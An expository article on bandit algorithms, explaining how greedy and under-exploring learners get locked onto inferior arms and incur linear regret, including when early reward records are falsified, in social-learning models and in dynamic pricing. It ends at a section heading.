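# Lock-in and linear regret in bandit algorithms with manipulated feedback

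## What is lock-in, and why does it make regret grow linearly?

A multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice. In each of T rounds, an algorithm picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward from that arm. It doesn't learn what reward the other arms would have given. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payout rates. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives other examples, such as a news site choosing which headline to show the next visitor, a website choosing an advertisement, and a doctor choosing a treatment for the next patient. The field began with a 1933 paper by Thompson, motivated by medical trials.

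Because the data come from the algorithm's own choices, an early mistake can become permanent. If the best arm does badly in its first few tries, the algorithm may stop playing it, and then it gets no new data to correct its estimate. Lock-in means that the algorithm plays inferior arms in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It can happen by chance or because someone tampers with the rewards that the algorithm records, and the tampering can be tiny compared with the damage it causes.

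### The model and four ways to play it

In the stochastic bandit, the basic version of the problem, each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the algorithm does not know, and each play of the arm yields an independent draw from it. An arm's true mean is the mean of its distribution. The best arm has the highest true mean, and any other arm's gap is the difference between that mean and its own. The algorithm observes only the reward of the arm it plays. This restriction is called "bandit feedback", and nearly everything about lock-in follows from it.

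Regret is the expected reward lost compared with always playing the best arm. Over T rounds, it equals T times the best true mean, minus the expected sum of the true means of the arms played. Because the formula uses true means, neither a lucky streak on a bad arm nor falsified feedback reduces regret. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) measures regret in true rewards even though its arms can inflate their own results, as when restaurants offer discounts to win better ratings.

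Some regret is unavoidable, because an algorithm has to try bad arms to find out that they are bad. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard term "no-regret" for an algorithm whose regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows. For any fixed set of arms, good algorithms do much better than that and keep regret to the order of log T. When regret is linear, the average loss per round does not go to zero.

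Take two arms that pay either 1 or 0. Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.7 and arm B with probability 0.5, so A is the best arm and B has a gap of 0.2. Playing B for a thousand rounds costs 200 in regret. The algorithm starts with one sample of each arm, its warm-up data, and then follows one of these rules:

- Greedy plays the arm with the highest average reward so far and never explores on purpose.
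- Epsilon-greedy does the same with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε picks an arm uniformly at random.
- UCB (upper confidence bound) plays the arm with the largest value of average + √(2 log T / n), where n counts the plays of that arm so far. The second term is a bonus for arms with few samples.
- Thompson sampling maintains a probability distribution over each arm's mean, updates it by Bayes' rule, draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. Each arm's chance of being played then equals its probability of being best, given the data.

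Suppose the warm-up sample of A is 0 and that of B is 1. Greedy then plays B in every round and never returns to A. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 plays A in the next round with probability 1/20, and Thompson sampling, if it starts from a uniform distribution on each mean, does so with probability 1/6, so both will return to A before long. UCB with T = 1,000 plays B once more and then returns to A in round four, whatever reward B gave in round three, because A's bonus gives it a score of 3.72 and B's score after two plays cannot exceed 3.63.

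### How greedy gets stuck on honest data

A's recorded average is 0 and stays 0 until A is played. B already has one success, so its average can shrink but never reach 0, and greedy would keep playing B even after a thousand failures in a row. This bad start has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, treat this one-sample case as the classic example of greedy failing. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that, for any number of arms, once some arm has a success, greedy never again plays an arm whose average is 0.

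Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a variant in which one arm always pays 1/2 and the other pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. After one sample of each, greedy gets stuck on the worse arm with probability 1/4, the chance that the better arm's single sample is 0. Foster and Rakhlin attribute this to partial feedback, not to data arriving one round at a time. If every round revealed the rewards of both arms, greedy would be averaging independent data, and in the original example arm A's average would approach 0.7 whichever arm the algorithm played.

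For A and B, 0.15 is only a lower bound, because greedy can end up on B in other ways. Greedy must eventually settle on one arm, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the argument for two arms. If greedy switched forever, it would sample both arms without end, and both averages would settle within half a gap of their true values. From then on greedy would never pick the worse arm, which contradicts the endless switching. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, identify the arm it settles on. If each arm has an unlimited list of future results, the running average along each list has a lowest value, and greedy settles on the arm whose lowest value is higher.

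Applied to A and B, this rule adds two more routes to lock-in:

- Both warm-up samples are 0, which has probability 0.15. Greedy then picks at random until one arm pays 1, and that arm wins for good. It is B with probability 5/12, which adds about 0.06.
- Both samples are 1, which has probability 0.35. B's running average is certain to dip below 0.5 at some point, so B can win only if A's does too. A random-walk calculation puts the chance of that at 9/49, so this route adds at most another 0.06.

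The full probability of lock-in therefore lies between 0.21 and 0.28.

### What being stuck costs

Let p be the probability that an algorithm is stuck from round T0 on, meaning that it plays one arm with gap D in every later round. Then

regret ≥ p × D × (T − T0).

No round contributes negative regret, so counting only the rounds after T0 in runs where the algorithm gets stuck gives a lower bound on expected regret. A share p of the runs get stuck, and each has T − T0 such rounds with regret D, so the bound is pD(T − T0). It grows linearly with T as long as p, D and T0 do not depend on T. For greedy on A and B, it is 0.15 × 0.2 × (T − 2), or about 0.03T. If the algorithm can get stuck on several different arms, their contributions add up. Zhou and colleagues write the linear part of greedy's regret as T times the sum, over the inferior arms, of each arm's gap times the probability of settling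 on it.

The loss of 0.03 per round is an average over two kinds of runs. In most runs, greedy settles on A and loses almost nothing after the first few rounds. In the rest, it loses 0.2 per round forever.

Linear growth describes regret over long horizons. Over a short horizon, the regret greedy avoids by not exploring can outweigh the risk of lock-in. For example, if another algorithm's regret on A and B is 10 log T (natural logarithm, with a made-up constant), it falls below greedy's only at around 1,300 to 1,800 rounds. Zhou and colleagues build on this by adding imaginary successes and trials to each arm's record. This makes early abandonment rarer, and the probability of settling on a bad arm falls exponentially as more are added. The regret curves look flat in their simulations over 5,000 rounds, but the growth is still linear, with a slope too small to see on the plot.

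The inequality also works backwards. If an algorithm's regret is at most C log T, then

p ≤ C log T / (D × (T − T0)).

With C = 10, D = 0.2, a million rounds and a small T0, p can be at most about 0.0007, and this limit keeps falling as T grows, while greedy's p stays at 0.15. So an algorithm with logarithmic regret cannot have a fixed positive chance of lock-in, at least when the rewards it records are the real ones. The guarantee of logarithmic regret depends on that condition and no longer holds once someone edits the data.

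Linear regret is possible even on honest data. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) start from the same calculation, which bounds the probability of regret above a fixed multiple of T by something of order log T / T. They then prove that algorithms tuned for the lowest possible expected regret, including Thompson sampling, fail with probability roughly 1/T, which is close to that bound. Their analysis indicates that a very large loss most likely occurs when the best arm gives low rewards in its first few plays and the algorithm then seldom returns to it, as in the example of A and B but with much lower probability.

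An algorithm with larger expected regret can have far thinner tails. Simchi-Levi and Zheng (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, give a rule whose probability of linear regret falls exponentially in √T. Leaving constants aside, that probability at a million rounds is e^(−1,000), rather than one in a million. The rule's expected regret is of order √(T log T), which is much larger than log T for a fixed pair of arms over a long horizon.

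### Lock-in, incomplete learning and linear regret

Permanent lock-in means that, in a single run, the algorithm never tries the best arm again after some round. Incomplete learning is a property of an algorithm on a given problem. Banihashem and colleagues define it as a positive probability that the algorithm chooses the best arm only finitely often over an infinite horizon. Greedy on A and B has this property because each run has a positive probability of permanent lock-in.

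The regret inequality needs a fixed T0, but incomplete learning doesn't specify when the best arm is last tried. If the algorithm stops trying the best arm for good with probability q > 0, then there is some round T0 such that, with probability at least q/2, the last try came before T0. The inequality then applies with p = q/2 and D equal to the smallest gap, so regret is linear.

Regret can grow linearly even when lock-in isn't permanent. An algorithm might keep trying the best arm forever, but so rarely that those tries make up a vanishing share of the rounds. Almost every round then still adds at least the smallest gap to the regret. Successful attacks on exploring algorithms have this effect, because these algorithms keep returning to the best arm.

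Linear regret can also arise without lock-in. Epsilon-greedy with ε fixed at 0.1 eventually identifies A as the better arm and plays it in 95% of rounds. It plays B in the other 5%, which adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to its regret per round for as long as it runs. Its estimates are sound, but it keeps exploring after it has enough information. Its regret per round is still only a third of greedy's floor of 0.03, so exploring too much is better than greedy's approach here, though both give linear regret. Shrinking the exploration rate over time solves the problem. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports a result of Auer and colleagues for the rate K/(d²t) in round t, where K is the number of arms and d is a number smaller than the smallest gap. Regret is then of order (K log T)/d². With K = 2 and d = 0.1, the rate is 200/t, so the algorithm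 chooses arms at random for the first 200 rounds and explores at a rate of 2% by round 10,000. Setting this rate requires knowing a lower limit for the gap in advance.

### Falsifying the first records

Now let somebody tamper with the warm-up data, and let greedy run as before.

If B reports a 1 whatever its true outcome, greedy locks onto B whenever A's first sample is 0. This happens with probability 0.30, twice the lower bound under honest feedback. If B is instead honest but an outsider records A's first outcome as 0, greedy locks onto B whenever B's first sample is 1, so the probability of lock-in is at least 0.50. With both changes, A's record is 0 and B's is 1, so greedy plays B in every remaining round.

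| Warm-up records | Lock-in on B from the first two records alone | Lock-in on B by any route | Regret at least, for large T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.15 | 0.21 to 0.28 | 0.03T |
| B's first outcome faked as 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.43 | 0.06T |
| A's first outcome recorded as 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.10T |
| Both changes | 1 | 1 | 0.20T |

The third column follows from the same reasoning as in the honest case. For example, when A's outcome is recorded as 0, an honest 0 from B starts the random race for the first success. B wins that race with probability 5/12, which brings the total to 17/24.

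Each change alters one reward by at most 1, so the total manipulation never exceeds 2, whatever the horizon. The loss it causes is 200 over a thousand rounds and 200,000 over a million. Greedy is unusually easy to attack, and against algorithms that explore, the total manipulation an attacker needs grows with T. Still, as in every attack in this literature, the total manipulation is small relative to T and the loss is proportional to T.

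### Why one false record fades and the other does not

The two falsifications are the same size, yet the one on A is much more effective. The reason is where the new data go.

B's faked success adds at most 1 to B's total, so after n plays of B it raises B's average by at most 1/n, which is 0.01 after a hundred plays and 0.001 after a thousand. A greedy algorithm stuck on B plays it every round, so honest samples dilute the false one as fast as possible. After a few thousand rounds, the algorithm has an accurate estimate of B, very close to 0.5.

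Greedy stays locked on B because A's record shows one try and no success in round three, and still shows that in round one million. The estimate for A is off by 0.7 the whole time, and greedy never samples A again to correct it. A fake reward on B therefore causes lock-in only if A also has some bad luck. If A's first sample is a 1, the effect of the fake reward fades, and greedy switches to A unless A's own average happens to fall. An outsider who writes a 0 into A's record doesn't need that bad luck, because the false 0 creates the lasting error directly.

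The same asymmetry appears without manipulated feedback. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) compares greedy with lil' UCB, a variant of UCB, and measures how far the recorded average of the best arm falls below its true mean. Under lil' UCB the shortfall quickly goes to zero. Under greedy it levels off above zero, because a run can get stuck on a worse arm only if the best arm's few samples were unrepresentatively low.

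Psychologists and organization theorists call this pattern the hot stove effect: people who have had one bad experience with something avoid it and so never learn that the experience was unusual. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that merely sampling a disappointing option less is enough to bias beliefs about it. In Denrell's example, an option is worth 0 on average and the learner starts with two samples. If they average +1, the learner takes ten more, and the expected final average is 2/12, or 1/6. If they average −1, the learner takes only one more, and the expected final average is −2/3. The two starting errors are equally likely, but the learner corrects the overestimate much more than the underestimate. With normally distributed payoffs of standard deviation 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below zero.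 The bias disappears in the long run if sampling continues. Greedy is the extreme case because it can stop sampling an option entirely after a bad impression, so the bias can remain in the long run.

Even a little exploration lets honest samples of A dilute the false one. If epsilon-greedy runs with ε = 0.1 and an outsider has written A's first outcome as 0, A's expected average after n honest samples is 0.7n/(n + 1), which passes B's 0.5 at the third sample. The algorithm tries A about once in 20 rounds, so recovery typically takes about 60 rounds and adds about 12 to the regret, an amount that does not grow with T. To keep A out for good, the outsider would have to keep falsifying its results whenever the algorithm tried it again.

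## Why do learners that explore too little get stuck even on honest feedback?

A learner that, unlike greedy, experiments deliberately and weighs every result correctly can still settle on an inferior arm for good. Economists discovered this in the 1970s. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who doesn't know how demand responds to price and must choose one of a few prices for each customer. Each price is an arm, and the seller learns about a price only by charging it.

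Rothschild's seller discounts future profit. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit from the next customer is worth 90% of the same profit now, and one from the customer after that is worth 81%. The seller follows the policy, including any experiments, that has the highest expected discounted profit. With positive probability, that policy settles permanently on the wrong price.

### Why stopping can be the best policy

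In a simplified, hypothetical example, a seller knows from long experience that the old price earns 0.5 per customer. At a new price, each sale brings a profit of 1, and either 70% or 30% of customers will buy. The seller considers the two rates equally likely. The new price therefore earns either 0.7 or 0.3 per customer, which is clearly better or clearly worse than the old one.

Every sale at the new price multiplies the odds that it is the good one by 7/3, and every refusal divides them by 7/3, so the odds depend only on how many more refusals than sales there have been. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the first customer refuses. The seller now gives the new price a 30% chance of being good and expects to earn 0.42 from it on the next customer, 0.08 less than at the old price. But there is a 0.42 probability of a sale, which would return the odds to even, and being at even odds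 is worth 0.53 more than using the old price forever. After discounting, that chance is worth 0.20, which is more than the 0.08 loss, so the seller does better by trying the new price again.

Once refusals outnumber sales by two, the seller's belief is down to 16%. Another try costs 0.14, and the chance of a sale that would make the seller more optimistic is now worth only 0.04, so the seller goes back to the old price. Sales at the old price give no information about the new one, so the belief stays at 16% and the seller makes the same choice for every later customer.

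If the new price is in fact the good one, refusals will at some point lead sales by two with probability (3/7)², or 18%. A more patient seller puts up with a longer run of refusals:

| Discount factor | Seller gives up when refusals lead by | Chance of abandoning a good price | Regret per customer if the new price is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the next customer counts) | 1 | 43% | 0.086 |
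| 0.9 | 2 | 18% | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3.4% | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.27% | 0.0005 |

(The seller in the first row tries the new price at all only because the two prices look equally good at the start.)

These sellers maximize their expected discounted profit, yet in every row regret grows in proportion to the number of customers. Regret weights all customers equally, while a seller with a discount factor of 0.9 gives the fiftieth customer less than 1% of the weight of the first. Most of a loss that continues forever therefore falls on customers to whom the seller gives little weight. Whether this kind of lock-in is a failure depends on whose interests regret is supposed to measure.

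Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, point out that this stopping is possible because a single experiment can have a minimum cost when the choices are discrete. In the example, that cost rises towards 0.2 as the belief in the new price falls, while the value of the information shrinks to zero, so the cost eventually exceeds the value.

### How far Rothschild's result extends

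With independent arms and a constant discount factor, the optimal strategy is to play the arm with the highest Gittins index, a number that depends only on that arm's own record. An arm's index is roughly the sure payment per round that would leave a player indifferent between taking the payment and continuing with the arm. In the pricing example, the seller stops trying the new price when its index drops below 0.5.

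Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, used this structure to prove a stronger result than Rothschild's. They allow any number of independent arms, even infinitely many, each with one of finitely many possible reward distributions. They show that the arm an optimal strategy selects at any time has a positive probability of remaining an optimal choice forever.

Banks and Sundaram guarantee survival for at least one type of the selected arm. While the player plays that arm, they get no new observations of the others, so the other arms' true types don't affect whether it survives. If another arm could be of a better type than the surviving one, there is therefore a positive probability that it is, and that the player stays locked in on the worse arm without finding out. Lock-in does no harm if only the best possible type can survive. Banks and Sundaram also prove that better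 types survive more easily under the monotone likelihood ratio property, a standard condition under which higher rewards are always evidence for better types. Without that condition, better types may not survive more easily.

Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the incomplete-learning result to a general bandit model in which the player's beliefs about an arm change only when the player uses it. They attributed incomplete learning to discounting. For problems where actions are not separate arms, Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, showed that a discounting agent's beliefs always converge under general conditions, but not necessarily to the truth. They also showed that complete learning is optimal in some of these problems and not in others.

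### What patience buys

If discounting causes lock-in, removing it should help. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One* (Kelly, 1981) shows that, as the discount factor approaches 1, the optimal policy for success-or-failure rewards tends toward playing the arm with the fewest failures so far. This rule cannot lock in, because any arm that sometimes fails collects failures until another arm has fewer. The player therefore keeps returning to every arm and learns every mean, which economists call complete learning.

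A policy with complete learning can identify the better arm and still keep losing reward by playing the worse one. If the least-failures rule runs forever on the arms from the first section, A with mean 0.7 and B with mean 0.5, A lasts 3.33 plays per failure on average and B lasts 2, so A gets 62.5% of the rounds. Each round on B loses 0.2 in expected reward, which averages to 0.075 per round overall. That is more than greedy loses on the same arms, even at the upper end of its lock-in probability. Although the least-failures rule is a limit of optimal policies, it is a poor way to play indefinitely.

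Index rules built for the undiscounted problem keep returning to every arm, but less and less often. In a version of UCB whose bonus grows with the logarithm of the round number, the score of a neglected arm rises without limit, so the algorithm always tries it again, at longer and longer intervals. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, describes this as a difference between schools. The school that grew out of Robbins's work puts complete learning first and reward second, while the school that follows Gittins trades learning against reward at a rate set by the discount factor.

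It was already known that an optimal agent's loss, averaged over its initial beliefs, goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. But that average can be small even if losses stay large for some truths the agent thought unlikely. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove that the loss per period vanishes even for the worst possible truth. This holds even when loss is measured over a much longer horizon than the one the agent cares about. In bandit terms, the slope of the linear regret goes to zero as patience grows, which is the pattern in the last column of the table.

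The proof starts by comparing an optimal policy with a crude one that tries every action many times and then commits to the action with the best average reward. The trial period barely reduces a patient agent's total reward, so the crude policy loses little, and under the agent's own beliefs an optimal policy can't be expected to lose more. Most of the proof converts this bound on expected loss into one that holds for each possible true environment.

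For this result, Fudenberg and He need to restrict the agent's initial beliefs. Roughly, the beliefs must cover all possibilities and be comparable to a standard smooth distribution, with no lump of probability on any single value. They give an example of an ordinary bandit whose prior has such a lump, where every optimal policy plays an inferior arm forever when the true parameter takes a particular value. The two-point belief in the pricing example also breaks the restriction, but patience still helps there, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For any fixed discount factor below 1, Rothschild's result still holds.

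### A queue of customers who each choose once

The other extreme is a learner with no patience. Suppose customers read the reviews of two products, buy one, leave a review and never come back. Each wants the best product for themselves, and nobody wants to test the doubtful one for everyone else's benefit. Banihashem and colleagues model this as a two-armed bandit. Agents arrive one at a time, see the full record of past rewards, choose an arm and add their own reward, 0 or 1, to the record. The record starts with N₀ warm-up samples of each arm.

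Real people are less tidy than the greedy algorithm, so the model gives them some room. An agent assigns each arm a score and picks the arm with the higher one. For an arm with average m after n samples, the score may be anything between

m − √(η/n) and m + √(η/n),

cut off at 0 and 1. The parameter η (eta) measures how far from the data an agent's judgement may stray. With η = 1 and 100 samples that average 0.6, any score from 0.5 to 0.7 is allowed. With η = 0 only the average itself is allowed, and the agents are greedy. The arm's true mean lies inside the interval with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2η), which is 73% for η = 1 and 99.5% for η = 3. Agents can differ from one another, and the same agent can be hopeful about one arm and gloomy about the other.

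Banihashem and colleagues show that, whatever the agents do within these limits, there is a probability of at least

p = (constant) × √((1 + η)/N₀) × e^(−C(η + N₀Δ²))

that no agent ever chooses the better arm. Here Δ is the gap, and the constants depend only on how close the true means may come to 0 or 1. Nothing in the formula depends on T. So for any fixed η the probability of permanent lock-in is fixed, and regret is at least pΔT.

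Suppose a greedy agent starts with N₀ warm-up samples of each arm, and the gap Δ between the arms is below the order of 1/√N₀, so the warm-up data cannot reliably separate them. The probability of failure is then at least of order 1/√N₀, and four times as much data only halves this bound. The older argument for greedy's failure relied on every warm-up sample of the best arm being 0. With a true mean of 0.7 and ten samples, that event has probability 0.000006, while 1/√10 is 0.32 before the constant factor is applied. Once N₀ is large compared with 1/Δ², the exponential factor in the bound dominates, and additional data greatly reduce the risk of failure. For a gap of 0.2, this happens at about 25 samples of each arm.

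### Why the better arm never gets another chance

The proof needs two pieces of bad luck. As before, each arm is treated as having a list of future results written out in advance. The better arm's warm-up average must come out below some threshold q₁, and the worse arm's running average must never drop below a higher threshold q₂, however often agents play it. If the thresholds are more than 2√(η/N₀) apart, agents can score the better arm no higher than q₁ + √(η/N₀) and the worse arm no lower than q₂ − √(η/N₀), which is larger. So the first agent picks the worse arm. That adds to the worse arm's record, which can only narrow its interval, and leaves the better arm's record unchanged, so every later agent picks the worse arm too.

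The first event has probability roughly e^(−CN₀(μ₁ − q₁)²), where μ₁ is the better arm's true mean. By a martingale argument, the second has probability proportional to the distance between q₂ and the worse arm's true mean. (A martingale is a random process whose expected next value always equals its current one.) The events concern different arms, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply. Banihashem and colleagues set both thresholds a few multiples of √(η/N₀) below the worse arm's true mean, which gives the formula for p.

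The probability of getting stuck can be positive but very small. If two arms have true means of 0.52 and 0.50 and each gets 1,600 warm-up samples, the standard error of each average is 0.0125. Greedy agents can then get stuck on the worse arm if the better arm's warm-up average is 0.49 or lower and the worse arm's average stays above 0.49. The first condition alone has a probability of about 1 in 120, because 0.49 is 2.4 standard errors below the better arm's true mean.

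For η = 1, the allowed scores reach 0.025 above and below each average. The better arm is certain to be shut out, whatever the agents' leanings, only if its average falls to about 0.43. That is seven standard errors below its true mean, and the chance of it is less than one in a trillion. Because the theorem has to cover even agents who lean towards the better arm as far as the rules permit, the failure rate it guarantees is negligible for any real platform. The theorem is more useful for the shape of its formula and for greedy agents, for whom the η in the exponent disappears.

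The theorem also assumes a fairly large warm-up. When the true means lie between c and 1 − c, each arm needs at least 64η/c² + 1/c samples, or 1,028 for c = 0.25 and η = 1. Some such condition is necessary because, with fewer than η samples, agents who are optimistic about the better arm and pessimistic about the worse one could score the worse arm at 0 and would always choose the better arm. For smaller warm-ups, Banihashem and colleagues prove a slightly weaker failure, in which a limited number of agents may try the better arm before everyone abandons it. The probability of this failure is still at least e^(−Cη), provided that agents treat the arms alike when they have seen only zeros and never rate an arm lower because it had more successes.

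### Optimists, pessimists and people who choose at random

Optimism is the only one of these leanings that helps, and it has to be strong. If every agent scores each arm at the top of its interval, regret is at most of order

T × e^(−cη) + η

for a fixed gap. The first term is lock-in, which becomes exponentially rarer as η grows, and the second is the price of trying the worse arm more often. So the exponential dependence on η in the lower bound is the right one, and no cleverer proof could remove it.

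The UCB rule of the first section, with its bonus of √(2 log T / n), behaves this way with η = 2 log T, which is 13.8 for a thousand rounds. When η grows like log T (with a large enough multiple), the lock-in term stays bounded, the second term is of order log T, and the guaranteed probability of failure becomes too small to matter. UCB's bonus has to grow with the horizon because any fixed level of confidence, even 99.9%, leaves a fixed probability of lock-in and therefore linear regret.

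Only some agents need to be optimists. If each agent is an optimist with probability q and otherwise behaves in any way the intervals permit, the second term becomes η/q. The optimists play the better arm often enough to make its record accurate, and the others then follow that record. If 1% of agents are extreme optimists with η of order log T, regret stays logarithmic, though with a constant about a hundred times larger.

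Pessimistic agents score each arm at the bottom of its confidence interval, but this caution does not spread their choices across arms. Their failure probability is as high as that of greedy agents, without the e^(−η) factor, even if some are more pessimistic than others. The penalty √(η/n) shrinks as an arm gathers samples, so it shrinks for the arm they are stuck on while the neglected arm keeps its full penalty.

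Whether random choice prevents lock-in depends on when the randomness stops. Epsilon-greedy escapes lock-in, as the previous section showed, because it never stops choosing at random. Agents that toss a coin whenever the two intervals overlap, or draw each score at random from its interval, choose the arm with the higher interval with certainty as soon as the intervals separate.

Thompson sampling returns to an arm with a bad record because its random draws occasionally fall far outside any fixed interval. Banihashem and colleagues consider agents who use Thompson sampling but move any draw outside the interval back to its edge. With a constant η, these agents can also lock in. With η of order log T, draws outside the interval are so rare over T rounds that the modified algorithm almost always behaves identically to the original.

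Agents who hold correct prior beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule can also get stuck, so the failure doesn't come from crude statistics. Suppose the true means are drawn from the agents' prior, under which arm 1 has an expected mean of 0.6 and arm 2 of 0.5, and each agent picks the arm with the higher expected mean given the record. Then with probability at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, no agent ever tries arm 2.

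To prove this, we track arm 1's expected lead over arm 2, given the record so far. The lead starts at 0.1, and Bayesian updating never changes its average. We stop each run when somebody first chooses arm 2, or at the end if nobody does. In runs where somebody chooses arm 2, the lead must have fallen to zero or below. In the other runs it is at most 1, so they must make up at least a tenth of all runs for the average to remain 0.1. Arm 2 may be the better arm in some of them, and if the prior density is bounded away from zero, regret averaged over the prior is linear.

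### Agents who stay for several rounds

All of these agents choose once, so they have no reason to experiment. Real customers often come back a few times. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) ask whether that is enough to keep the group from getting stuck. Each agent controls an episode of m consecutive rounds and chooses the best plan for those rounds, so an agent may well test a doubtful arm early to use it later. These small tests might add up across agents.

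For any fixed m, there is a positive probability that the better arm gets only a handful of tries from all agents together, and regret averaged over the prior is linear. This holds whether agents care about the total of their rewards, the best one (a user who prompts an AI several times and keeps the best image) or the worst one (a driver who relies on an autopilot and wants no crashes). In the model, each try also has a small cost, and agents can skip a round. The regret result requires that cost to be small enough.

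The argument has to change because an agent may now rationally choose the arm that currently looks worse. The question becomes whether an arm would still look worse after m − 1 more successes, the most an agent could see within one episode and still act on. If it would, the agent cannot gain by testing it.

Suppose episodes last five rounds and the prior on arm 2's mean is uniform, so its expected mean starts at 1/2. After five failures in a row, four imagined successes would raise the estimate to only 5/11, which is below 1/2, while arm 1's expected mean started above 1/2. If arm 1's record does not then deteriorate, which happens with positive probability, no agent pulls arm 2 again.

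Learners that explore too little do not always get stuck. If payoffs are deterministic and an agent with two rounds cares only about the better of the two results, the first agent tries both arms, and every later agent knows both payoffs. With random payoffs, agents also avoid getting stuck if they care only about their best result (or only about their worst), cannot skip rounds, and break ties at random. For example, an agent who wants one success and gets it in the first round is indifferent among the remaining choices, so it picks at random and sometimes tries the neglected arm. If agents can skip rounds, and either break ties in favour of skipping or face a small penalty for each try, this indifference no longer leads to exploration.

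The proven lower bound on the probability of failure falls exponentially with m, but how the true probability depends on episode length is unknown. It probably falls too, as the example of the patient sellers above suggests, because a longer episode gives an agent more time to profit from what a test reveals.

### When the feedback keeps coming but says nothing

In every case so far, the learner got stuck because it never tried one of the arms. A seller setting prices can get stuck even though each new customer supplies data, because the data are useless. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who knows that demand follows one of two curves. In its linear example, the seller can charge any price p from 0.5 to 1.5, and the share of customers who buy is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under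 the second.

The two demand curves cross at a price of 1, where half of the customers buy under either curve. A sale at that price is equally likely under both, and so is a refusal, so Bayes' rule leaves the seller's belief unchanged. Harrison and colleagues call such a price uninformative.

The seller follows the pricing version of greedy, charging each customer the price with the highest expected revenue under the current belief. If the seller gives the second curve a probability of 2/3, the expected demand is 1 − 0.5p, and the price that maximises revenue is exactly 1. The seller learns nothing from charging that price, so the belief stays the same and the seller keeps charging it.

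The seller's belief drifts toward 2/3 even without very bad luck. As it approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1, each sale gives less information, and the belief moves in smaller steps. Harrison and colleagues prove that with linear demand curves the belief can never cross 2/3.

This lets us calculate the exact probability that the seller gets stuck. Suppose the seller initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second curve. If the second curve is true, this belief should rise to 1, but it cannot get past 2/3, so it converges to 2/3 with certainty. If the first curve is true, the belief ends at either 0 or 2/3. The final belief, averaged over both cases, must equal the initial 1/2, so the chance of ending at 2/3 when the first curve is true must also be 1/2. Overall, the seller gets stuck with probability 3/4.

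A stuck seller earns 0.5 per customer, which is 8.2% less than the best possible revenue if the first curve is true and 6.3% less if the second is. Weighted by how often each happens, the loss is 5.2% of the ideal revenue per customer. In simulations of 10,000 sales histories by Harrison and colleagues, the accumulated loss rose from the ideal revenue of 14.5 customers after 250 sales attempts to that of 27.4 customers after 500, which is also 5.2% of one customer's ideal revenue per attempt.

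The price of 1 is not the best price under either demand curve and is attractive only under a mixture of the two. This seller is therefore not misled by a decoy, which is a possible but false account of the rewards that makes the arm in use look best.

Two crossing curves do not always create a trap. In a second example, with S-shaped (logit) curves that cross at a price of 0.95, the seller's preferred price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief passes 0.54. The seller never charges close to 0.95, so every customer is informative, the belief approaches the truth exponentially fast, and the total loss levels off at a few customers' worth of revenue.

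A seller who looks ahead can get stuck too. McLennan showed in 1984, with two linear demand curves, that the optimal policy of a discounting seller can converge on the uninformative price. Loertscher and McLennan extended this to any number of possible truths, for agents whose discount factor is positive but small. The cause is the same slow drift. Near the critical belief, a continuous policy prescribes very little experimentation, so the next belief can't be much further from the trap than the current one, but it can be much closer.

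A seller who knows which price is uninformative can avoid getting stuck with little loss. Harrison and colleagues test two repairs on the linear example and prove that both keep the total loss below a constant, however many customers arrive. The first forbids prices within a fixed distance of 1. With a distance of 0.2, the loss levels off at about seven customers' worth of revenue. The second charges the greedy price unless the belief is within a trigger distance of 2/3, in which case it charges a test price. With a test price of 0.5 and a trigger distance of 0.3, the loss over 2,000 customers is 4.1 customers' worth of revenue. Setting the test price to 1 by mistake raises this loss to between 113 and 144 customers' worth, depending on the trigger distance, because 1 is the only price that gives the seller no information.

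Harrison and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the first repair beyond two demand curves. They were more hopeful about extending the second, in which the seller experiments whenever learning slows down, because a seller can detect a slowdown without knowing in advance which price causes it.

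## Which decision problems contain such a trap?

The seller who kept charging a price of 1 got stuck because both possible demand curves gave the same sales at that price. If the seller had known something else about demand, the trap might not have existed. Prior knowledge limits what the rewards can be, so it often lets a learner draw conclusions about an arm without playing it. Slivkins and colleagues, whose paper supplied the one-sample example of greedy failing, work out exactly which problems can trap a greedy learner when the list of possible rewards is finite.

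### Reward structures and decoys

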